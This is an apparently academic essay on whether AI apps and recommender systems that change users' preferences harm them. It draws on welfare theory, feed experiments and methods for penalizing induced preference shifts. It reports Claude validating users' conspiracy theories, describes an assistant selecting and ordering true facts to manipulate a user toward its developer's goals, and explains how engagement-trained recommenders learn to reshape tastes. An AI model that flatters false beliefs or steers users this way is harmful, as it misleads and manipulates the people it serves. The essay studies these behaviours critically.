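When *d* is positive, she ends up preferring the cello, and by that preference the app harmed her. When *d* is negative, she ends up with the opposite preference, and by that one the app was good for her. Every cell of the table includes the same two months, and neither month teaches her anything false. If we kept alternating them, the starting point would matter less and less, but the order would still matter. Eventually, she would end each month of rehearsals with *d* at about 2.3 and each month of videos with *d* at about −1.3, so the result would depend on which month came last. We could average over the two orders, but we would need a reason to give them equal weight.

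Real preferences may be less easily moved than these, but the order in which someone hears arguments can have a similar effect. If Anna first hears that nobody needs to justify how they relax, she may be unmoved when someone tells her how long it takes to recover a lost skill. If she had heard about the recovery time first, she might have gone straight back to practising.

J. David Velleman made a more general objection to Brandt. Nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's mind to make that possible. Many alterations would work, and different ones might leave her wanting different things.

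Yudkowsky acknowledges much of this. He uses *spread* for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and he expects that different possible futures of Fred would probably design different AIs. The programmers have to choose the starting point, and different starting points may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own criterion. Yudkowsky doesn't mind, as long as humanity ends up in "a Nice Place to Live". That may be a reasonable attitude to the future of the species, but it doesn't help us judge whether Anna was harmed, because her endpoints may rank the cello and videos differently.

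### The economists' "true" preferences

Economists turned to idealization because people's actual choices are inconsistent. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, describes an experiment in which workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar, to be delivered a week later. Their choices depended on whether the researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon, which should make no difference. Many behavioural economists responded by trying to recover the "true" preferences behind such choices, a method called *preference purification*. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), for example, wrote of what people would choose if they had complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

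Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this method in 2016. As Beck explains their argument, the method assumes that everyone contains an inner rational agent and that a surrounding psychological shell distorts this agent's sensible preferences. Purifying a person's preferences means removing the effects of the shell. But they argue that no plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent, and that without the agent there are no true preferences to find.

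The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied with the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets them right afterwards. We can say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that she has a second, wiser self inside her.

Beck develops this reply by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality depends on how someone formed her attitudes, whereas structural rationality depends on whether they fit together. To illustrate, he imagines a billionaire who will pay you to believe *p*, *if p then q*, and *not-q*. If the money would save humanity, good reasoning might lead you to adopt all three beliefs, but they would still be inconsistent. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if she were structurally rational. This definition doesn't require an inner agent,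 because it doesn't matter whether any process in her head would produce those preferences.

The coherence test settles the case of the woman who regrets her binges, but not Anna's. Before the app, Anna's love of the cello fitted in with her friendships and plans, and a year later her preference for videos fits in with an evening routine she likes. The test would have been more useful halfway through the year, if she was watching clips every night and regretting it every morning. Even then, her preferences could have become coherent either if she watched less or if she stopped regretting it. The app led her to stop regretting it, and her preferences then passed the test.

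In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) reject later approval as a sufficient test of nudges that change what people want. For example, a cafeteria that introduces smaller plates might correct an illusion that leads people to take too much food, or it might just make them feel that a large helping is greedy. Customers could be equally satisfied in both cases, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether the plates removed a bias or created one.

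Fabian and Dold propose relying on "agentic" preferences, which people develop by trying to become who they want to be or feel they ought to be. Someone who hopes to be an astronaut might join a gymnastics club and take a course in astrochemistry. If she loves the course but keeps missing the gym and isn't upset about falling behind in her training, a research job may suit her better. By repeatedly making choices and adjusting them, she can arrive at fairly stable preferences that meet her psychological needs for autonomy, competence and close relationships.

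This account gives a plausible reason to prefer Anna's old evenings. She probably came to love the cello through years of trial and adjustment, and playing in the quartet gave her skill and company. But the account favours the cello partly because it includes needs that people have whether or not they prefer to meet them, so it no longer relies on preferences alone. AI could also influence the feelings that guide the process. For example, an AI companion that praised everything Joan tried could make many lives feel as if they suited her.

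Bart Engelen and Viktor Ivanković defend the more general idea that some preferences are truer than others. In *What I Really, Really Want*, they describe true preferences as more fundamental and stable than passing impulses, and as expressing who we are. This description works for someone who wants to get fit but is too lazy to go for a run. After a year of watching videos, though, Anna may have a stable preference for them and may say it expresses who she is now.

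The most recent defence, Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), is more modest. It defends a view based on the preferences people could form with accurate information and careful judgment, rather than those they actually have or those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Like Beck, Fumagalli replies to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden that we can check whether a preference is informed and consistent without assuming that a special process produced it. He adds that such preferences tend to serve people better, since someone with inconsistent preferences may pay for a series of changes that leaves them where they started, much as Joan did with her companion's two personalities.

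Fumagalli illustrates his view with a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If her choice varies with circumstances that don't affect her welfare, they leave open which option is better, unless some of her choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Fumagalli and Beck seem to have answered the charge that purification requires an inner rational agent. But Anna chose the cello before the app and videos after it, and if she was not mistaken either time, this method leaves open which was better for her that year.

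### Whether idealization escapes the circle

Idealizing a person's preferences is a way of influencing her, because we give her information and experiences that change what she wants. We can treat the resulting preferences as a better standard than those the app produced only if we can say which influences inform a person and which corrupt her.

Part of the answer is to ask what people would want if they knew the facts. The users who adopted conspiracy theories after Claude validated them would presumably change their minds, so we can disregard the preferences that rested on their mistake. We can also exclude the influence of exhaustion and drugs, as Brandt excluded that of rewards and prestige. We could then disregard the abducted doctor's current preferences if she would want her children back after a long rest. If she still wanted only to scrub floors, we would need another reason to say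 that the sect had corrupted her preferences.

Appealing to truth doesn't settle Anna's case, because a month of clips both teaches her what video evenings are like and makes her fonder of them. If she can learn this only by watching, we can't keep what she learned and discard the change in taste. Yudkowsky would include whichever changes she would want her extrapolation to take into account. But Anna might call the month conditioning before she goes through it, and afterwards call it the discovery of a pleasure she had been too snobbish to try. If we say that an influence corrupts her when it leads her away from what is good for her, we need a standard of her good that doesn't depend on her preferences, as Enoch suspected.

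The problem becomes practical if an AI system provides the information. Nobody can consider every relevant fact, so the system has to select some, and a selection of true facts can mislead. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives the example of a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of a certain group. Each report may be accurate, but viewers come to think that the group commits more crimes than others. An assistant that helped Anna decide whether to rejoin the quartet could influence her in the same way by starting with the cost of lessons and the number of amateur groups that break up. If it could predict how she would respond to each fact, it could choose and order the facts to produce the idealized preference that suited its developer.

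### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney proposes a less demanding idealization, designed for judging what AI systems say to people. A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* for a choice if she

- has received all the available information that is relevant to it, and
- has had enough time to think, given how difficult it is.

Available information means what humanity as a whole can consult, such as the public internet, rather than every fact there is. Tarsney doesn't assume that Anna draws the right conclusions from it, reasons well, or has unlimited time. He sets the standard this low so that researchers could put people in similar conditions and see what they decide. Nobody knows what a perfectly rational Anna would want, and a company that claimed to know could use that claim to impose its own values on her.

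On Tarsney's definition, a statement is *deceptive* if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she would enjoy rejoining the quartet, but would put it at 60 per cent if she had all the information and enough time. A statement that lowers her estimate to 30 per cent is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 90 per cent, because 90 is further from 60 than 40 is. A statement is *manipulative* if it tends to lead her to an option that she would, in semi-ideal conditions, consider worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. In those conditions she judges what is right for her in her actual circumstances, much as Railton's adviser does, so she can conclude that her actual self ought to find out more before deciding.

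These definitions don't require us to know what an AI system believes or intends. They also count influence as manipulative even if the person is aware of it, as people often are with advertising. But they don't count a system as manipulative if it persuades someone without engaging her reasoning and she would endorse the result, so the definitions are more useful for judging harm than for judging whether the system respected her.

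To test a system, researchers would compare what people choose without it, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can cheaply produce many variants of each model. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context.

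Tarsney's definition works best for a single conversation, which is unlikely to change what someone fundamentally cares about. If a chatbot talks Anna into buying an expensive cello, it hardly matters whether we ask her to reconsider as she was before the conversation or after it. After a year of using a system, that choice may matter a great deal. The earlier Anna might read everything about video apps, think for a week and endorse playing the cello, while the later Anna might read the same material and endorse watching videos. The definition does not specify which of them to consult.

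Researchers could test whether an app changes people's idealized preferences by randomly assigning some people to use it for a year and others to do without it, then giving both groups the same information and the same amount of time to think. If the groups then preferred similar ways of spending their evenings, their shared view would be a reasonable standard for judging the app. If they didn't, the difference would show how far the app had changed people in ways that information and reflection don't reverse, but not which group was better off.

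Using AI systems to supply the missing context would bring back the question of who selects the facts. Tarsney would want strong assurance that the systems' training was politically and ideologically neutral before any government required people to use them. He suggests collecting the human feedback from a random sample of the population, which would stop a company or party from choosing people who share its views. But if most people in the sample have used recommenders for years, many more of them will resemble the later Anna than the earlier one.

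## Standards that do not rest on preferences

A population that has come to resemble the later Anna is a problem only if preferences decide what is good for her. Hedonists and objective list theorists deny that they do. Hedonists judge her welfare by how happy she is, and objective list theorists judge it by whether she has goods such as friends and knowledge. On either view, her new taste for videos is one more effect of the app. It may affect her welfare, since people tend to enjoy what they want, but it doesn't change the standard for judging her welfare.

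The drawback is that these standards can conflict with what a person values at every point in her life. A hedonist might conclude that a monk who has always valued austerity, and still does, would have been better off with a more pleasurable life.

### Happiness as a common scale

Suppose a device could record how pleasant each evening is for Anna, from −10 for misery to +10 for bliss. Evenings with the cello would have averaged 5, while evenings of video average 4. On a hedonist view, the app leaves her 1 point worse off per evening on average, and we don't need to ask what she prefers in either year to conclude this. The device also uses the same units throughout, which the own-time standard could not guarantee.

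Hedonism also handles cravings well. On this view, making Anna want videos more does her no good unless she also enjoys them more. Joan misses her AI companion more each month but enjoys it less, so by this standard she benefits less from it.

If another year of clips raised Anna's enjoyment of her evenings from 4 to 6, a hedonist would have to say the app benefited her. This isn't circular, because pleasure is not a judgment about the app. Anna gains something by enjoying her evenings more, whether or not she approves of how that happened. But the company can still get a better result by this standard by changing Anna instead of improving its videos.

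Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes an extreme case. The rulers condition children to like the work they will be assigned and hand out a drug called soma to relieve any remaining unhappiness. If the citizens feel as good as they seem to, hedonism implies that the conditioning benefits them. It also implies that the sect benefited the abducted doctor, provided she is happy enough scrubbing floors.

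A hedonist could reply that Huxley's citizens miss the deeper pleasures of love and discovery, but a better drug would supply those too. A more convincing reply is that the rulers wrong their subjects without making them worse off. Hedonists can also point out that most of us approve of an antidepressant that makes life more pleasant, though it too changes the patient and not her circumstances. The comparison is fair for someone who takes the drug and keeps her family and work, but it does little to remove the pity people feel for the doctor, who lost both.

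### Satisfaction scores that shift with aspirations

Nobody has such a device, so researchers ask people how they are doing, and the answers may not measure pleasure. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) distinguishes happiness in the hedonist's sense from life satisfaction, which is a person's overall evaluation of how her life is going. Some philosophers treat life satisfaction as a theory of welfare in its own right. Applying that theory to Anna's case would bring the circularity back, because the app may have changed the standard she uses to evaluate her life.

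Many surveys ask people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Average scores have stayed flat for decades in many countries that grew much richer. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) compare two explanations. According to the *hedonic treadmill* hypothesis, people get used to better conditions and feel no happier. According to the *rescaling* hypothesis, people do feel happier, but they grade their lives more strictly because their idea of the best possible life has improved. Both fit the same survey answers, and no study has definitively distinguished between them.

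Prati and Senik work out what follows if people change how they use the satisfaction scale over time. Their method uses people's ratings of both their past and present lives, and allows for errors of memory. Suppose a man in Ukraine rated his life 6 in both 2018 and 2023, but in 2023 he also rated his 2018 life 8. If he remembers correctly, his life has fallen from 8 to 6 on the scale he uses now. Average reported satisfaction in Ukraine was in fact about the same in both years, but the corrected index shows that the Russian invasion lowered satisfaction significantly. The correction also reverses the association between childbirth and satisfaction, making it positive.

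It is hard to believe that the invasion left Ukrainians as satisfied as before, so this is good evidence that uncorrected scores can hide a serious harm. The method is less useful for Anna. She might have rated her last year in the quartet at 7 at the time, but might rate the same year at 4 now that she no longer sees the point of rehearsing. The correction would treat the difference as a change in how she uses the scale, when it may come from a change in what she wants. We would then be judging the cello by her later preferences without noticing.

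Reported satisfaction can fall when a life gets better. *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* (Berggren, 2026) builds a model from two older ideas. Arthur Schopenhauer held that people raise their expectations as their circumstances improve, so the sense of improvement fades. The economist Frank Knight held that welfare depends partly on learning to want better and more demanding things. In the model, people invest in refining their tastes, which is valuable in itself but also raises the standard by which they judge their lives.

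A change in what a person wants can lower her satisfaction and still leave her better off, as a simplified example shows. Suppose Anna's satisfaction equals what she achieves minus what she aspires to. A music course improves her playing from 5 to 7, but it also trains her ear, so her aspiration rises from 3 to 6. Her satisfaction falls from 2 to 1. If the trained ear is worth more than 1 in its own right, she is better off overall, though a satisfaction survey would record a decline. An app could have the opposite effect if it led Anna to stop attempting anything difficult, because she would be more satisfied but could be worse off overall.

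Berggren recommends adding measures of changing expectations, meaning and personal growth to satisfaction surveys. This is sensible if personal growth is valuable in itself, which is an assumption of the model that a hedonist would dispute.

### Nussbaum's central capabilities

Objective list theorists hold that some goods are valuable in themselves, and Martha Nussbaum's list is among the best known. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she asks what each person is able to do and to be. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, and a *capability* is a real opportunity for it. In Amartya Sen's example, a fasting person and a starving person eat equally little, but only the fasting person could choose to eat.

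Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Sen prefers not to fix a list, but Nussbaum replies in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that capabilities can help define justice only if we specify which matter most.

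The list supports a firm verdict on the sect while it holds the doctor captive. The verdict is less obvious once the sect unlocks the door and she stays. Nussbaum distinguishes *internal* capabilities, which are a person's developed abilities and traits, from *combined* capabilities, which also require circumstances in which she can use them. The unlocked door gives the doctor those circumstances, but if two years of isolation and drugs have destroyed her ability to reflect on how she lives, which is part of practical reason, she still lacks the combined capability.

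Anna's losses are much smaller. Her playing is rusty, but she can go back to the quartet whenever she likes, and the list includes play and affiliation, not the cello specifically. An influence that changes what people want but not their opportunities reduces their capabilities only if it also damages an ability. On this approach, Anna has probably suffered no deprivation.

Nussbaum offers the list for political purposes and as a basis for constitutional thought, not for judging cases like this one. It sets a threshold that governments should help everyone reach, and she declines to give a comprehensive assessment of how well people live. She also denies that we can measure the different capabilities on a single numerical scale without distortion, so we could not score Anna's two lives and subtract one score from the other.

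A philosopher could instead use a fuller list of goods, including achievement and friendship, and count what Anna actually does. Watching videos would then probably rank below playing in the quartet. But suppose the app had led her from the quartet to a chess club. Both offer skill and company, and no plausible list ranks one above the other. The change is a harm by her earlier preferences and a benefit by her later ones, but the list doesn't show it to be either. Many people would accept that, since little seems to be at stake. Anna would not have accepted it before the change, because she loved the cello rather than skilled activity in general.

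### The paternalism objection

If a list of what is good for people favours one life over another, it can imply that a woman is wasting her evenings even though she is content with them. Critics worry about who would write the list and how it would be used. A government could use it to override people's choices, and a company could use it to justify reshaping people's tastes as being good for them.

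Nussbaum answers that governments should promote capabilities and leave functionings to the individual. Giving people the opportunity to be healthy respects their choices in a way that making them healthy does not. The philosopher Richard Arneson would allow governments to push people into healthy lifestyles, but Nussbaum and Sen would not. She makes exceptions for children, who have to go to school, and for respectful treatment, which a government must not let its citizens give up for money.

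Under this reply, Anna remains free to choose how she spends her evenings, but the question of who may influence the way she chooses is left open. Expanding people's capabilities also influences how they choose. Nussbaum welcomes this influence, arguing that the presence of capabilities in a society encourages people to hope for more and prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences. She can call that an improvement because her standard does not depend on what people wanted before or afterwards. A critic who rejects her standard has no reason to treat this influence as an exception.

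The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued in 2015 that policy should defer to people's values even if some other theory of welfare is true. They call this position *pragmatic subjectivism* and hold that legitimate policy "must not impose an external standard of wellbeing on people". Beck describes their view in *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare*. On this view, even if hedonism is true and the members of a town's choir would have more fun at the cinema, the council should still go by what the singers value.

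A value here is a fairly robust attitude in favour of something, which the person takes to give her reasons for acting. Others can therefore defer to a person's values without honouring her every choice. If a man values his health but keeps buying cake, his canteen's managers can move the fruit to the front and still claim to respect him.

Pragmatic subjectivism is persuasive as a limit on what governments may do, and it answers much of the paternalism objection. A list theorist can believe that Anna is worse off and also that no official should act on that belief. But the position is about when governments may legitimately act, so it does not settle whether the app harmed her. It also does not specify which values count when an influence has changed them, and a regulator who deferred to Anna's current values might be deferring partly to the company that shaped them.

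### Preferences as evidence of welfare

There is a way to use preferences without making them the standard. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, start from cost-benefit analysis, which measures how much a policy benefits people by what they would pay for it. They deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, and because people do not always prefer things for their own sake. But they think preferences are reliable *indicators* of welfare under two conditions:

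- the person is concerned with her own interests;
- she is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them.

Treating preference satisfaction as evidence of welfare appeals to officials who would rather not choose a theory of welfare. *Can an evidential account justify relying on* quotes Hausman's later statement that preference satisfaction can serve as evidence "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts". Fumagalli defends a different view, that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences.

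The evidential view avoids the circularity because it treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, and evidence can change while what is good for her stays the same. If someone warms a thermometer in her hand, the reading goes up but the room stays cold. Similarly, Anna's +5 reflects what her preferences now indicate, and we can ask whether the app has made them less reliable as evidence.

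Beck supports this view with an argument from the philosopher Richard Kraut, who denies that anything is good for a person simply because she wants it. If a miracle changed only what someone wants, whatever made a thing good for her before would still make it good for her. The argument is convincing about food and friendship but less convincing about the cello, because much of what was good about playing was Anna's delight in it, which may have gone when she stopped wanting to play. A preference theorist would reject the argument altogether.

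Anna meets the first of the two conditions, because she was thinking of her own interests both before the app and after it. It is harder to say whether she was a good judge of those interests, as the second condition requires. Before the app she was partly guessing about video evenings, and afterward the app had shaped her opinion of them.

To settle this, we need some idea of what Anna's interests are. Common sense is often enough. We can see without a theory of welfare that the users who believed in conspiracies that Claude had validated were poor judges of whether to leave their families. But hedonists and objective list theorists could disagree about what Anna ought to be judging, so officials can remain neutral between theories of welfare only while the theories agree.

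### Beck's argument about large interventions

Beck asks how economists should choose between the preferences people show in different circumstances. The coherence test works well for small nudges because they don't change a person's other attitudes. For example, moving the cakes in a canteen doesn't make anyone give up training for a marathon.

Larger interventions may also change the other attitudes. In 2007, Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Residents protested, but most approved once the centre was closed to cars. Perhaps they had wrongly expected the shops to close, in which case their preferences stayed the same and the better-informed judgment should count. But living in a car-free centre may also have changed how much they liked being outdoors, or how much they cared about a quick journey to work. Their other attitudes would then fit their opposition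 before the change and their approval after it, so coherence would not show which preference should count.

Beck thinks the "agentic" preferences that Fabian and Dold recommend have the same problem. They are more stable than a passing wish for cake, but a large enough intervention can change them too. He is also wary of meta-preferences, because assuming that people generally have a settled preference about what to want comes close to reviving the idea of an inner rational agent.

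His remedy is to treat a person's preferences as a range. Decision theorists already do something similar with beliefs: an adviser might put a student's chance of an academic job somewhere between 3 and 10 per cent, because a single figure would be too precise. Beck combines this idea with the method of Bernheim and Rangel. In an example of Bernheim's, Simon has two standing tickets for a football match and would sell them for

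- €20 when he is thinking about his career,
- €30 when he is thinking about the match,
- €100 when he wrongly believes that the tickets are for seats.

We discard the €100 figure because it rests on a mistake, and conclude that using the tickets is worth between €20 and €30 to him. That range is enough to show that buying them for him at €10 would make him better off.

Sometimes the range is too wide to help. Suppose an efficient appliance gives its buyer an even chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000. If he counts losses and gains equally, the appliance is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = +€250. If he counts losses double, it is worth −€250. Beck would then bring in evidence that does not depend on preferences, such as a randomized trial of how the appliance affects people's lives. But if that evidence points to a value outside the range, one the person would not accept in any circumstances,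 Beck thinks officials should not act on it, for the reason Haybron and Tiberius give.

If we can put Anna's two sets of scores on one scale, her range runs from −6 to +5. Like the range for any pure change of basic preferences, it includes zero, so we need evidence other than her preferences to judge whether the app harmed her. Her preferences only limit how large a harm or benefit we may claim.

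This improves on judging by later approval. If the app strengthened Anna's craving until an evening of videos was worth 12 to her, the top of the range would rise to +9, but the company would still need independent evidence that she had gained anything. The proposal is weakest in treating her preferences as a range. Anna was never undecided, since she clearly preferred the cello one year and videos the next. Beck admits that his proposal largely reframes the problem, but defends it as more useful for assessing policy than giving up.

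Beck also leaves open what the independent measure should be, and expects the answer to vary with the setting. One could start by asking people what matters to them. For *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected over a million choices between 126 aspects of well-being from 3,358 people. Such data could supply weights for a list of goods, but those weights are themselves preferences, so they can serve as a check only if the AI's influence has not changed them.

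### Whether AI is a large-scale intervention

Beck writes about carbon taxes and new transport systems and does not discuss AI. In his argument, how deeply an intervention changes people matters more than how many people it affects. An assistant that corrects the spelling of hundreds of millions of users probably doesn't change their other attitudes, so we can judge it as we would judge a nudge. An AI companion that one lonely person talks to every night for years could change what she thinks of friendship, and therefore the attitudes we would use to check her preference for the companion.

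The evidence that AI changes people this deeply is still limited. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warm models changed some of people's intentions and beliefs about AI, but this doesn't show that their wider values shifted. It would be reasonable to apply Beck's argument to companions and recommenders that people use heavily for years, but not yet to AI in general.

Widespread use also makes independent evidence harder to collect. When nearly everyone uses similar systems, a user's friends may also change their tastes and their idea of a normal evening. A trial could take the app away from Anna for a year and measure her sleep, mood and friendships. But if other members of her quartet still have the app, the trial won't show what her life would have been like in a town without it, because there may be no quartet for her to go back to.

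## Recommender systems that change their users' tastes

Nobody can observe how Anna's year would have gone in a town without the app, but researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of users and compared those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Most of these experiments measure political attitudes or time online rather than tastes such as a love of the cello. They are still useful evidence on whether recommenders change what people want, and they are easier to interpret if you know roughly how a recommender works.

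### How a feed learns from its users

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. The system represents her tastes as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers inferred from what she has watched, liked and shared. Each time she needs more videos, the system

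- narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates;
- predicts how long she would watch each one, and whether she would like or share it;
- combines these predictions into a score, using weights that reflect the company's business goals;
- sends her the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores.

Her reactions then update the embedding, which affects the next batch.

A recommender system can change a user's tastes while measuring them. Suppose Anna is tired and watches a clip of a skateboarding dog to the end. The system raises its estimate of her interest in dogs and shows her more of them. If she grows fond of them, an estimate that was too high a month ago is now correct. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) calls this preference construction, because using the system helps to shape the preferences it is supposed to discover. The system can also keep underestimating an interest.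 If it rarely shows Anna chamber music, she has few chances to reveal that she likes it.

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign that seems to have corrected an error of this kind by accident. In 2022 the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, it raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think that some users had always liked celebrity videos more than the system estimated, that the reminders revealed this, and that the system then showed them more celebrities. If so, the campaign changed these users' feeds without changing their tastes.

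### Systems that gain from changing tastes

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them or because people who feel strongly about something watch more of it. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by moving people towards the easier tastes, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Developers may train a recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for its results. If the reward is total engagement over a long period, training favours choices that make users easier to satisfy, even if no engineer intended this.

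Suppose Anna watches clips of chamber music for 20 minutes an evening. She would watch comedy for only 10 minutes an evening during the first month, but for 60 once she had come to like it. A system trained to maximize tonight's viewing would show her music, while one trained to maximize the year's viewing would do better with comedy, because it would lose 300 minutes in the first month and make them up in about eight evenings.

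A system can also change tastes without gaining from it. The one trained on tonight's viewing might show Anna the skateboarding dog only because she is likely to watch it, and she might grow fond of dogs anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' work, argues from this possibility that making systems short-sighted is not enough. Whether the system had an incentive to change Anna's tastes or changed them as a side effect matters for prevention, and perhaps for blame. But if she ends up with the same evenings and the same tastes in both cases, the verdicts are still −6 and +5.

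### Exposure, habit, belief and taste

A person may watch more videos without any change in her basic preferences. Anna might watch more because the app has found better clips, and then her viewing should fall if she gets her old feed back. She might pick up her phone out of habit, which two weeks away from it could break. Or the clips might have convinced her that hardly anyone her age plays in a quartet, which she could check. Her basic preferences have changed only if she would still choose videos after getting her old feed back, losing the habit and learning the facts.

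Switching a feed back is therefore a helpful but inconclusive test. If an effect disappears at once, it probably came from what people were seeing, but one that persists could be a habit, a belief or a new taste.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social network X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Roughly a quarter had already been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

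| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and they are modest. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who moved to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one.

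The experiment can't show directly whether these effects reverse, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had been using it before the study, and their attitudes didn't change after seven weeks without it. This could mean that the algorithm had changed their attitudes lastingly or that it had never changed them. The asymmetry might also arise because people who choose a chronological feed are easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues still found it after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but they acknowledge that the two groups could differ in ways they did not measure.

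They also found a way the effects could last. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Those feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching back would not have restored what they used to see, so a lasting change in attitudes could come from a lasting change in exposure.

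Choosing whom to follow is closer to a taste than anything else in the study. The attitudes are harder to classify, because someone who now gives crime a higher priority may care more about safety or may believe that crime has risen.

### Other experiments on feeds

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange posts on X for 1,256 Americans. After three days of normal use, some people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and others saw more. A week later, those who had seen fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling,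 but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Because that survey came so soon, it can't show whether the change in warmth lasted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives, such as one that favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives reduced how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect after a week, which suggests that such effects do not simply keep growing. The comparison is rough, since the rankings were different and the browser extension didn't change what people saw on their phones.

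The strongest evidence that tastes are stable comes from *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), an experiment with an Indian video platform. The platform replaced the personalized feeds of two million users with randomly selected posts, while six million others kept theirs. Over a month, users with random feeds spent 35 per cent less time on the platform and saw 27 per cent fewer "toxic" posts, meaning hostile political posts aimed at minorities. But they were 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Their political attitudes were indistinguishable from the control group's, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' behaviour depends mainly on tastes they already had.

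The platform may have helped form those tastes. Kalra's users had personalized feeds before the experiment, so it tested the effect of switching an algorithm off. The half of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment that did the same found no effect. If the feed had given someone a taste for hateful videos over the previous year, that taste could easily have survived a month of random ones. Kalra has good evidence that a month of different posts does little to change people, but this doesn't show where their tastes came from.

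Together, the experiments give good evidence that rankings can shift some attitudes slightly within weeks, but little evidence about Anna's kind of change. A year-long trial like the one for idealized preferences would test that better, as long as the participants had never used a recommender before and all got the same feed afterwards.

Even that test would miss some of a recommender's influence. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post also learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If musicians now write for viewers who leave after five seconds, someone with a random or chronological feed will see the results too.

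### Carroll and colleagues' method

Experiments reveal a change in people's tastes only after it has happened to somebody. Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting such changes before a company releases a recommender, and training the system to avoid those that look unsafe. Their work is an early attempt to penalize changes in preference directly, which ordinary measures of engagement do not do.

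The method starts with records of what an existing system showed people and what they chose. A model trained on these records estimates a user's current tastes and how they will develop. These estimates rely on an assumed rule connecting tastes to choices, for instance that people are more likely to pick what they value more. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it select items to show a simulated user, have the model predict her choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

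The predicted tastes then need something to be compared with. Carroll and colleagues call a change "safe" if they have no particular reason to worry about it, and they measure how far the new recommender departs from it by

distance = the sum over time of [value of what she chooses, by her predicted tastes − value of the same things, by her "safe" tastes].

They suggest two sets of safe tastes. One is her initial tastes, which they describe as a very crude choice because people's tastes change for many good reasons. The other is the tastes she would develop if the feed were random, which they call *natural preference shifts*. This approximates an *inaction baseline*, which is how her tastes would have developed if the system had done nothing.

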